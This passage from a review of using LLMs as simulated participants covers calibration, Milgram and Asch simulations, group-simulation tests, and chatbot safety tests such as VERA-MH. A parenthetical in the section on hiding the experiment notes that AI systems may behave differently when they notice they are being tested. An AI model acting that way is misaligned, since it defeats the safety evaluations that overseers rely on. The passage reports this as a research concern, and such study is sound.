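Lin and colleagues call this user drift and trace it to LLMs' training data. In ordinary life people choose their coaches, and athletes more often end up in technical conversations, so an LLM learns to associate technical conversations with athletes. Asking it to continue a technical conversation is therefore like running an observational study of people who chose a technical coach, not an experiment.

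Researchers check for drift with a negative control, which is a question about something the treatment couldn't have changed, such as the simulated person's race. If the answers differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the groups no longer contain the same kinds of people. The check needs no human data, so it can be used even for an experiment that nobody could run on people. But it works only if the question is related to whatever has drifted, so asking about race might not reveal a difference in fitness. A simulation that passes may also still respond to the treatment in a way that no human would.

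The remedy is to describe the person in more detail and keep those details the same in both groups. Lin and colleagues ask the LLM for the missing details under both treatments, pick one set of answers at random, and add it to both descriptions. This reduced the bias substantially when the details were relevant to the treatment and the outcome. Less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

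### Whether a forecast needs the right mechanism

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) argues that even if a simulation passes all these checks and its effects match those of real experiments, the match doesn't show why the simulation gave those results. The LLM might be drawing on what it learned in training about people and experiments. It might be complying with its prompt, for example by acting persuaded because it has just read something persuasive. If the simulated people interact, the results might also emerge from their interactions. Different combinations of these three causes can produce the same output, so a good fit can't identify which combination produced the results.

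Participants who answer alone can't produce the third kind of result, but the first two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a leaflet raises willingness to be vaccinated by 3 points, both in reality and in a simulation. If the LLM was going by the usual result of vaccination leaflets, it would predict about 3 points for a badly written one too. If it was acting persuaded, it would predict a rise for any leaflet that sounded convincing, even on a subject where people never change their minds. Both explanations fit the result for the leaflet that researchers have tested, but they lead to different predictions for the next one. This is the same equifinality as in the river models, and more data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

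Changing the conditions of a simulation might help identify what produces its results. Li and Ji ran a test of this kind by reversing the messages. For simulations with interacting agents, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) similarly recommends intervening on the proposed cause and measuring what happens, because a pattern alone doesn't identify the rule that produced it.

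Many people only want a forecast, and a forecast doesn't require an explanation. Sailors predicted tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them. The position paper accepts that GPT-4 predicted real effects well, including some from after its training, and that simulations may be used to make forecasts and suggest hypotheses. But it objects to treating simulations as a substitute for evidence from people.

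The evidence for forecasting has become stronger. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked LLMs to forecast the results of studies from their registered plans. The results first became public in 2026, after the LLMs' training data ended, so the LLMs couldn't have memorized them. Vivalt collected forecasts of 889 effects from 39 papers and concentrated on those that could be converted to a common scale. On that scale, the best LLM had a median error of 0.054 standard deviations, which is less than one point on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The LLM did substantially better than forecasting zero every time, which would also produce small errors because many effects in economics are small. It also did better than forecasting the average effect of the other papers. Some large mistakes raised its mean error to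 0.093. Its mean squared error was 0.0218, equivalent to a root mean squared error of about 0.15, which gives large mistakes more weight.

These forecasts didn't require a simulated participant for every real one. A researcher who wants only the size of an effect may do as well by asking the model for it directly. This also avoids producing simulated transcripts that readers might mistake for an explanation of the effect.

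The reply holds when the new experiment resembles those in the forecaster's record and the user needs a prediction but not an explanation for it. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested methods that use LLMs to predict behaviour from written descriptions of experiments. The methods often picked up accidental patterns that looked predictive. Under new experimental conditions, their predictions could be wildly inaccurate and sometimes reversed the true relationship. Standard validation techniques did not reveal this problem.

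Further training on experiments may extend the range in which forecasts work. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLMs on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and predictions improved even for studies the LLMs had not seen. Their headline improvement of 36 percent is in how closely the LLM matches the distribution of people's answers. Given Li and Ji's results, we can't assume that predictions of effects improved as much.

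### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated participants. One is heuristic validation, in which a researcher shows that an LLM resembles people in some cases and then treats the two as interchangeable in related ones. The evidence of resemblance might be a high correlation between simulated and human effects, or that readers can't tell simulated answers from real ones. Hullman and colleagues think this is fine for exploring ideas, but say it can't guarantee that an estimate is free of systematic bias, even with better prompts and fine-tuning.

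They explain why with two conditions from the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, which together would justify replacing people outright. First, the LLM must not have been trained on the kind of scenarios the researcher wants to study, or its performance in tests will overstate its performance on new scenarios. This is hard to establish for commercial LLMs, whose makers rarely publish their training data. Second, replacing human answers with simulated ones must not change the averages the researcher uses to calculate the result. In an experiment, that means the LLM's errors must be the same on average in the treatment and control groups, as they were for Simulation A but not Simulation B.

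Small errors can violate the second condition. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, an LLM labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but an analysis based on its labels was biased by about 30 percent. The analysis's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Hullman and colleagues also point out that a researcher who could be confident of meeting this condition would no longer need the simulation.

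The alternative is statistical calibration, which measures the LLM's error on a small human sample and subtracts it. Suppose a researcher simulates 10,000 people answering a yes-or-no question, and 62 percent say yes. The researcher then picks 200 of the 10,000 cases at random and gets answers from the real people. Of these, 50 percent say yes, while the simulations of the same 200 people gave 58 percent. The LLM's error is therefore 8 points, and the corrected estimate is

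0.62 − (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.54

The LLM predicted fewer yes answers from the 200 real people than from the whole 10,000, so the 200 probably lean slightly towards no by chance. The method therefore adjusts their 50 percent upwards. In an experiment, the researcher makes the same correction separately in the treatment and control groups, then subtracts one result from the other.

The correction removes the bias no matter how inaccurate the LLM is, but an inaccurate LLM adds noise. With 200 people and no simulations, the standard error is 3.5 points. If each simulated answer matches the person's real one 80 percent of the time, the standard error of the corrected estimate falls to 3.1 points. At 60 percent, it is 4.5 points, which is worse than using no simulations.

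Prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving the LLM a weight, *λ*:

estimate = human average − *λ* × (simulated average for the 200 − simulated average for the 10,000)

With *λ* = 1 this gives 0.50 − (0.58 − 0.62), which is 0.54 as before. With *λ* = 0 the LLM's answers have no effect and the estimate is 0.50. The researcher chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. For the LLM that matches people 60 percent of the time, the best weight is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.51 and a standard error just below 3.5 points. With large enough samples, a well-chosen weight never makes the estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone.

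Researchers can use the same mathematics to plan a mixed-subjects design, a study that combines real and simulated participants. The gains so far are small, partly because people are hard to predict. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 more human decisions. But simulated answers cost so little that a small gain can still be worth having. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software for dividing a budget between real and simulated participants.

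The method needs human answers to the question being studied, from the population being studied. A company testing an advertisement can collect 200 of them in an afternoon, but a researcher can't collect any for an experiment that would be dangerous or that concerns a situation nobody has yet faced. Li and Ji suggest borrowing the correction from a similar experiment, which assumes that the LLM makes the same error in both. Their own data give some reason to doubt this, because differences between countries accounted for 12 to 16 percent of the variation in the errors on effects, compared with about 1 percent for the realism errors. A correction that works in Portugal might well fail in Morocco. When there is no similar experiment, they recommend changing the content of the intervention and checking that the simulated answers change coherently, but they warn that coherent answers can still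 be wrong.

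## Obedience and group experiments too harmful to repeat

Researchers can correct simulated answers with human ones only if they can ask some humans. Human answers exist for one of the best-known experiments in psychology, but nobody is allowed to collect more.

In 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began testing how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when someone in charge told them to. Each participant played a teacher who had to punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels such as "Slight Shock" and "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but the participants didn't know that. When they hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, such as "the experiment requires that you continue". In the version Milgram published in 1963, the learner pounded on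 the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards fell silent. Of the 40 participants, all men, 26 went to 450 volts.

Many of the 40 men sweated, trembled or laughed uncontrollably. A university ethics committee would not approve the experiment today, because it deceived people, pressed them to continue after they had asked to stop, and caused some of them severe distress. The result is imprecise. Even if the men had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true obedience rate would run from about 50 to 78 percent, so simulations in which 52 percent or 76 percent obeyed would both be compatible with it.

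### Simulating Milgram's participants

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) used GPT-3, an early LLM, to play the participants. The program wrote the experiment as a story, changed the participant's name from run to run, and had the LLM continue the story at each shock. It treated the first sentence of the continuation as the participant's action. Because that sentence could describe any action, the program then had the LLM make two binary judgments about it, whether the participant gave the shock and whether the participant stopped the experiment. A participant who hesitated or refused heard the next of Milgram's prods.

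The researchers reported that the simulation reproduced Milgram's main finding. They also plotted the points at which simulated and real participants stopped, but noted that the two were not directly comparable. GPT-3's training data probably included many accounts of Milgram's experiment, so the researchers also ran new variants of their experiments, whose exact wording could not have been in that data. This guards against an LLM that repeats a memorized account, but less well against one that has learned that ordinary people obey and applies this lesson to any scene with an authority and a victim.

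Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these possibilities for a gentler experiment. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors in about 37 percent of trials. Bose gave LLMs the same task in four forms. The prompt either named the Asch experiment or described a routine group task, and the material was either Asch's lines or invented strings of symbols. The table gives the share of trials in which the LLM conformed, in percent:

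| LLM | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In some transcripts it stated the correct answer and then followed the group instead. Testing with invented material alone would not have exposed the problem, because the LLM still conformed in 39 percent of those trials, close to the human rate. Bose does not conclude that the LLM recognised the experiment and acted out the expected result, because the words "conformity experiment" may work as an instruction to conform. Under either explanation, the LLM would match people because the prompt named the experiment.

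Newer LLMs may also refuse to take part, since their makers train them to avoid causing harm. Bose encountered refusals even in an experiment far milder than Milgram's, in which participants divide points between members of two meaningless groups. Refusals were more common in some conditions than in others, and adding one sentence to the prompt that described the participant as either agreeable or disagreeable sharply reduced them. Suppose an LLM refuses to play 60 of 100 participants in Milgram's experiment, and 36 of the other 40 go to 450 volts. Excluding the refusals gives an obedience rate of 90 percent, and counting them as disobedience gives 36 percent. Neither figure is strong evidence about people, because a human participant who walks out is responding to the victim, while the LLM may be responding to its training.

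### What researchers may still observe

In 2009 Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment that stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out in the version he copied. Of Milgram's 40 participants in that version, 33 went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 continued to the end. Burger screened out people who seemed likely to find the experience too upsetting, told the rest repeatedly that they could leave, and ended the session as soon as they had decided whether to go on. Seventy percent were willing to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's version, a difference that chance could explain.

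If Burger's participants who passed 150 volts had gone on to the end at the same rate as in the 1960s, the final rate would have been 0.70 × 26/33, or 55 percent. But the 26/33 comes from Milgram's data. People today might be just as willing to pass 150 volts but much quicker to stop when the learner falls silent, and Burger's data would not show the difference. A simulation that matches Burger's 70 percent has been checked against data up to 150 volts, but its behaviour above that is extrapolation, like O'Hagan's predictions for efforts outside the measured range.

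Virtual reality lets researchers test higher shock levels because there is no real victim. In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues had 34 people give shocks to a computer-generated woman. All of them knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, but the 23 who could see and hear her tended to react as if they were, including with physical signs of stress. The method is useful for studying how people feel while they obey. It is weaker evidence of how many would obey if the victim were real, because someone who keeps pressing the switches may be distressed by the scene and still know that nobody is suffering.

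Milgram's own variations are better evidence for testing a simulation. Between August 1961 and May 1962 he changed one feature of the experiment after another, mostly with 40 new participants each time:

| Variation | Went to 450 volts (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Learner in another room, pounds on the wall | 65 |
| Learner's protests audible through the wall | 62.5 |
| Learner in the same room | 40 |
| Participant must press the learner's hand onto the shock plate | 30 |
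| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 21 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 10 |
| Someone else works the switches while the participant assists | 92.5 |

If about 65 percent of simulated participants obeyed in every condition, the simulation would match the famous result but almost nothing else in the table. To pass, it would need an obedience rate that changed with the victim's closeness, the authority's absence and the example of other people, in roughly the right proportions. Oreskes and colleagues wanted this kind of variety in the evidence for a model. But these percentages also appear in textbooks, so an LLM may have learned the whole table. A fairer test would use a variation that nobody has published. Researchers could write down the simulation's prediction, run the variation on real people up to 150 volts, and compare the two. This would be a held-out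 test of the part that ethics committees allow, though everything above 150 volts would remain unchecked.

### When simulated people interact

Milgram's participants mostly faced the experimenter alone. In many other experiments, the outcome depends on how group members respond to one another, so a simulation that is accurate about every individual can still be wrong about the group.

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a test called REFLEX from 30 classic human studies, mostly of groups and none of obedience. One study found that people contribute more to a common fund when they can pay to punish those who contribute little. The researchers tested eight LLMs in two ways. First, the LLM read a description of the study and judged which way the effect would go. Then it played all the participants over several rounds, seeing only what each participant would see, while a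 conventional program worked out the consequences of their actions. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so random guessing would score about zero.

The best LLM, GLM-5.3, judged the direction of each effect correctly in 92.0 percent of cases and wrongly in 7.3 percent, for a score of 0.847. When it acted out the same studies, the effect went in the right direction in 66.0 percent of runs and the wrong direction in 20.7 percent, for a score of 0.453. All the other LLMs also did worse at acting than at judging, with acting scores between 0.14 and 0.31.

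One cause is that an LLM's simulated actions may not match its own predictions of how people act. In one of the original studies, a single early upvote on a comment made later readers more likely to upvote it. LLMs can predict this effect, but it did not appear in Zheng and colleagues' runs. All 12 simulated readers upvoted the comment whether its score started at −1, 0 or +1. Comparing the simulated upvote rate with a real one would probably have revealed this fault.

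Their other explanation is more troubling for anyone who validates simulated people one at a time. They show it with an invented game for two players, A and B, who each choose 0 or 1 in two rounds and succeed if their second choices match. Both choose at random in the first round, and A always repeats that choice in the second. In the control condition B doesn't learn what A chose, and also repeats the first choice. In the treatment condition B sees A's choice. A human B copies it, while a simulated B does the opposite. The four possible first rounds are equally likely:

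| First choices (A, B) | Second choices, control | Second choices, people who see | Second choices, LLMs that see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| How often B chooses 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How often the choices match | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Among both people and LLMs, A and B each choose 1 exactly half the time in both rounds and both conditions, so comparing those rates would show no difference between the two groups. But seeing A's choice raises the success rate by 1/2 among people and lowers it by 1/2 among LLMs. The groups differ only in how B's choice depends on A's, so a researcher needs a record of both players' choices together to detect the difference.

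The example proves that this failure is possible but doesn't prove that it explains the low scores. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the separate steps. They offer indirect evidence that simulations did worse when more stages lay between the change in conditions and the outcome. They coded the number of stages by hand on a four-level scale. The eight LLMs' average score for studies of networks and communication fell from 0.596 when judging to 0.011 when acting. For social psychology, the field closest to Milgram's work, it barely fell, from 0.521 to 0.508.

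The gap between judging and acting may also exaggerate how much goes wrong in the acting. These are classic studies, so part of GLM-5.3's judging score of 0.847 could come from memory of the published results. However, telling its simulated participants what it had predicted raised the acting score only to 0.520, an increase that could be chance. The tasks were achievable, since simple written rules for the participants scored 0.853. GLM-5.3 wrote those rules in one attempt, with full knowledge of how each environment worked.

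Small changes in wording mattered more than the information the participants received. The LLM's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across paraphrases of the instruction to play a role. Asking the LLM directly looks like the better method for predicting only the direction of an effect, as it did for Vivalt's forecasts in economics. But memory helps most with direct judgement, which also doesn't help explain how a group reaches its outcome.

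### Hiding the experiment from the LLM

An LLM that recognises an experiment might produce the textbook result without simulating anyone. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) examined how often this could happen by showing LLMs the instructions from published simulations of groups and asking what the experiment was and what result to expect. In a pilot with 39 papers, the LLMs of the time guessed correctly in 50.8 percent of cases. In the full review of 576 simulations from 350 papers, six newer LLMs guessed correctly in 65.2 percent.

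The researchers attribute the increase to more capable LLMs, although the two sets of papers also differed. Nor does recognising an experiment when asked prove that the LLM's behaviour depends on it. Bose's two Llama models didn't conform even when the prompt named Asch. (Whether AI systems behave differently when they notice that someone is testing them matters for safety tests as well.)

The acronym stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, and remember what has happened. The prompt should exercise minimal control, so it shouldn't tell agents to behave in the way the study claims to discover. Agents should also be unaware of the hypothesis, and researchers should check realism against data from people. Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six requirements, and of those that reported enough to judge, only 36 percent compared their results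 with human data. The exact percentages deserve some caution because LLMs did much of the judging, and in a small sample they agreed only moderately with human reviewers about whether a prompt steered the agents.

More informative are the five published simulations that the researchers repeated with the faults removed:

| Simulation | Main change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of fake news | Deleted an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of believers fell from 56 to 33 percent |
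| Telephone game | Deleted an instruction to pass the message on accurately | The message changed faster |
| Following the herd | Replaced a tally of other agents' answers with a discussion | Agents switched answers less often |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading them | Balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent |
| Growth of a social network | Hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents still had far more friends than the rest |

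The fourth change tests recognition, unlike the first two, which removed orders that had produced the result. According to a theory from the 1940s, later extended, a group of three is balanced if all are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all are enemies. The only unbalanced pattern is a person with two friends who dislike each other. In the original design, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning and changed their relationships to fit it. In the new design, they tended to notice the conflict and keep both friends. When the researchers tested their changes separately, hiding the purpose reduced the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, giving the agents varied profiles reduced it by 14, and adding interaction alone made hardly any difference.

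The new results are not necessarily closer to human behaviour, because these comparisons are between two versions of a simulation. If an effect disappears when the instruction to produce it is removed from the prompt, the original simulation was not evidence that the effect emerges by itself. But real people do follow crowds and favour news that suits them, so the revised simulation may now understate these effects.

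*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests avoiding recognition by using LLMs trained only on old texts. An LLM trained on nothing written after 1950 couldn't have learned about Milgram's experiments. His table of variations would then be a held-out test, with real people, real distress and the full range of voltages, and nobody would have to repeat the experiment. Such LLMs are still small and might do badly just because of their size. If one did well, it would be a model of people in Milgram's time, and researchers would still have to argue that people today respond in the same way.

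### Believable, robust and plausible

Many researchers have relied on weaker checks. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers in which LLM agents interact. In 22 of them the main check was subjective, and 15 used no other kind. Subjective checks included asking people, or another LLM, whether the agents seemed believable, and arguing that the results looked like well-known social patterns. Twelve papers used human data as a main check, but sometimes compared the wrong behavior. If a simulation is meant to show how a platform's algorithm affects its users, its agents need to share posts and form ties as users do, and showing that their posts read like real ones does little to support it.

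Most of the papers also reported only one run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimated that a modest simulation with 100 agents would cost about $100 per run with a capable LLM at 2025 prices. Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repeats of every combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost about $100,000.

Even many runs with the same prompt may not reveal how much the results depend on trivial choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt told both players that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their points, either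 in a paragraph or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. With GPT-5.2, the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The two formats differed by about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, by 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by only 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game usually made little difference.

Nobody could have guessed from the text which of these choices mattered, so Ye and colleagues propose robustness audits, in which researchers vary the design and wording of a simulation and report which conclusions survive. A simulation that only suggests an idea needs a light audit, one that claims to explain a social process needs a thorough one, and one that guides policy needs the most demanding. This scaling also answers the objection about cost. An audit can rule out general claims that rest on fragile results, but a robust result can still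 be wrong about people. DeepSeek's 1-point difference doesn't show that it cooperates as people do, and the simulated survey respondents gave the same wrong answers week after week.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, address the separate problem of whether a simulation produces its result in the way that people do. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce a person's skill at multiplication, although few people multiply that way. Their scale grades a simulation by what its makers have committed themselves to. Applied to a simulation of Milgram's experiment, it might look like this:

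| Level | What the researchers add | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents give and receive orders, with no particular result to reproduce |
| 1 | A measurable target | About 65 percent go to 450 volts |
| 2 | A hypothesis, and an account of which parts of the program stand for which real causes | Participants obey less when they can see the victim suffer, and the scene in the prompt stands for what they see |
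| 3 | Evidence that could count against the hypothesis | Real and simulated obedience as the victim comes closer |

A simulation that is only believable reaches Level 1 at most. That may be enough for a demonstration, but not for predicting the effect of an untried change, because the prediction depends on which parts of the simulation cause the result. Zhao and colleagues also warn against using tests of the agents to draw conclusions about the group. An agent may remember conversations correctly, but REFLEX gives reason to doubt that working components produce a realistic group.

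The scale makes a claim easier to challenge, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how likely the claim is to be true. A simulation reaches Level 3 with any relevant evidence, and researchers in each field decide how much is enough. For Milgram's experiment, evidence of how people behave above 150 volts would still have to come from the 1960s.

### Hypotheses without evidence

Some researchers defend these simulations only as a way to explore ideas. Larooij and Törnberg, after a largely critical review, suggest that simulated groups may be most useful early in research, when they let researchers try out ideas quickly. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated AI companies, their customers, investors and regulators to study what happens when the testers of AI systems keep their questions secret. In the simulation, secrecy usually brought test scores closer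 to customer satisfaction, but on a few tests it widened the gap. They describe the simulation as "a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor", and leave it to others to find out whether the same thing happens in real markets.

Using simulations to suggest ideas is reasonable, since scientists may take an idea from anywhere if they then test it. Ye and colleagues reply that many researchers go further and use such simulations to assess public-health measures and platform rules. They also ask for some robustness even when a simulation only suggests ideas, because an idea that depends on a bulleted list is hardly worth pursuing.

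The defence also assumes that someone can run the test. Suppose a simulation of Milgram's experiment suggests that participants would stop sooner if a card on the desk reminded them that they were free to leave. A researcher could put the card on the desk, follow Burger's rules, and count how many people refuse to go past 150 volts. But if the simulation suggests that the card works only after the learner falls silent, no ethics committee would allow the experiment needed to check this.

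## Simulated users in distress as a test of chatbots

An ethics committee would also stop a company from giving suicidal people an untested chatbot as an experiment. But suicidal people already use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week express a suicidal plan or intention to ChatGPT. It also cites lawsuits claiming that chatbots contributed to suicides by encouraging them and by discouraging people from seeking help. Developers therefore need to know, before release, how a chatbot responds to somebody who is suicidal or delusional.

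A common solution is to have an LLM play the user. It reads a description of a person in distress and talks to the chatbot, and a second LLM grades the transcript. Only the user is simulated, while the chatbot is the real product. If the chatbot explains suicide methods to the simulated user, then it is capable of doing so, even if no real person would have written exactly those messages. Passing is weaker evidence, because a real person might write something that the simulated user never would.

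### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. It comes from Spring Health, a mental health care company. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, and *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 100 simulated people, or personas, instead of the original 10.

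Clinicians decided that 30 personas should be at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. Within each group, the developers assigned other traits at random, such as age, money troubles, social isolation, past suicidal thoughts and how openly the person talks about them. LLMs then wrote short biographies and suggested phrases for the personas to use, and clinicians checked the results. To discourage stereotypes, the developers left out race and didn't tell the LLMs the personas' names.

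The virtual diabetic patients have traits that vary together as they do in real people. VERA-MH assigns each trait independently, although isolated people, for example, may also be less open. It also sets the proportion of simulated users at each level of risk to cover a range, not to match the people who use chatbots. A chatbot's VERA-MH score therefore does not estimate how often it fails real users.

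Each persona has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several paragraphs of correct prose, described their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers changed the instructions, and also told the LLM to leave if continuing seemed unlikely to help. Many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration. Tuning the instructions in this way removes only the faults that the developers notice.

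The grading LLM then works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, in five areas:

| Area | Example of a response with high potential for harm |
| --- | --- |
| Detects potential risk | Ignores a statement that suggests suicidal thoughts |
| Confirms risk | Doesn't ask an ambiguous user about suicidal thoughts or safety |
| Guides to human care | Offers no crisis resources |
| Supportive conversation | Shames the user |
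| Follows AI boundaries | Encourages the user to rely on AI instead of people |

The other possible ratings are "suboptimal", "best practice" and "not relevant". The questions in each area start with the most serious faults, and the first fault found decides the rating. This order lets developers see what went wrong, but it also means a single answer can move a chatbot from the best rating to the worst.

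### Whether the grader agrees with clinicians

Bentley and colleagues tested the grading on 90 conversations, which they generated with the original 10 personas and three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation in all five areas. The researchers measured agreement with a formula that allows for chance:

agreement = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The clinicians gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 pairwise comparisons, or 17 percent. If their ratings had been paired at random, about 72 percent of the pairs would have differed. Corrected for chance, the clinicians' agreement was therefore about 1 − 0.17/0.72, or 0.76 (0.77 using unrounded figures). The researchers also compared four grading LLMs with the clinicians' majority verdict and found agreement between 0.77 and 0.82.

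The LLMs agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, but missed between 15 and 23 percent of the ratings of high potential harm. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the same form, which the LLMs also used. The study shows that an LLM can apply the form much as these clinicians do, but not that a chatbot with a high score makes suicidal people safer.

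An outside grader may also misjudge how a conversation felt to the user. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked shoppers to rate their own satisfaction after talking to an AI shopping assistant, then had an LLM and other people estimate it from the transcripts. The shoppers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with the LLM's estimates and 0.16 with the other people's, but the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with each other. Agreement between outside graders is therefore poor evidence that they are right about what the user felt. This matters more for judging whether a user felt supported than for checking whether a chatbot gave a crisis number, which anyone can see in the transcript.

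### Whether the simulated user behaves like a person

A perfect grader can't correct for an unrealistic user. Suppose a chatbot fails 2 percent of users who speak openly about suicide and 30 percent of those who only hint at it, and that the simulated users are more open than real ones:

| | Chatbot fails | Share of simulated users | Share of real users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open users | 2% | 80% | 20% |
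| Guarded users | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Overall failure rate | | 7.6% | 24.4% |

The numbers above are invented, but Bentley and colleagues found reason to worry about openness. They asked clinicians to rate how openly each simulated user had spoken, on three levels. The ratings matched the level in the prompt only 36.5 percent of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Most of the misses were by one level. A persona meant to be at the most guarded level can miss only by seeming more open, so misses at that level make the hardest cases easier. The clinicians recognised the intended level of suicide risk much more often, in 71.6 percent of ratings, and usually rated it lower than intended when they missed it.

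The clinicians' median realism rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4 for how the simulated users presented their problems and 3 for how they communicated. The clinicians said the simulated users repeated themselves, and the developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they said earlier in the conversation. Belli and colleagues warn against relying on the realism ratings. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people tend to be more direct with a chatbot, and nobody has settled what the simulated conversations should resemble.

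Bentley and colleagues say that VERA-MH should not be used as a certificate of safety. The risk-based standards for medical models would require much stronger evidence about the simulated users for that use. Using VERA-MH to find faults before release is easier to defend, and it costs an estimated $220 or so per chatbot.

### Simulated customers were easier to serve

For ordinary requests, researchers can compare simulated users with people directly. Two studies in 2026 did so with τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent (an LLM that can use software tools) handles customers' requests to a shop or an airline. An LLM normally plays the customer, but the researchers gave the same instructions to human participants and had them talk to the same agent.

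*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The agent being tested succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Most general-purpose LLMs made the agent look better than it was. They gave complete information early, stayed polite and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 percent of the human messages, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent.

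More capable LLMs were not reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also wrote a prompt to correct the faults they had found and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but overall similarity to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index, and the simulated success rates moved further from the human ones. Four LLMs that their developers had trained to imitate people had the opposite bias, in that the agent did worse with them than with humans. The researchers attribute this to the LLMs' difficulty following the task instructions.

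The average success rate can hide much of the error. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first ran the shop's tasks five times each with a simulated customer. They then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent), so the simulated average was 50 percent by design. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, close to the simulated average. But within each of the six levels, the simulated and human rates differed by 15.1 points on average. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but with only 39 percent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulator.

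The result for the hardest tasks may be partly an artefact. Some tasks that failed in all five simulated runs probably did so by chance, and would have done better in another five. This can't easily explain the gap at 60 percent, which is near the middle of the range.

The simulator also represented some groups worse than others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 people in each group:

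| Group | Agent's success with people (%) | Average gap from the simulation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0 | 18.9 |

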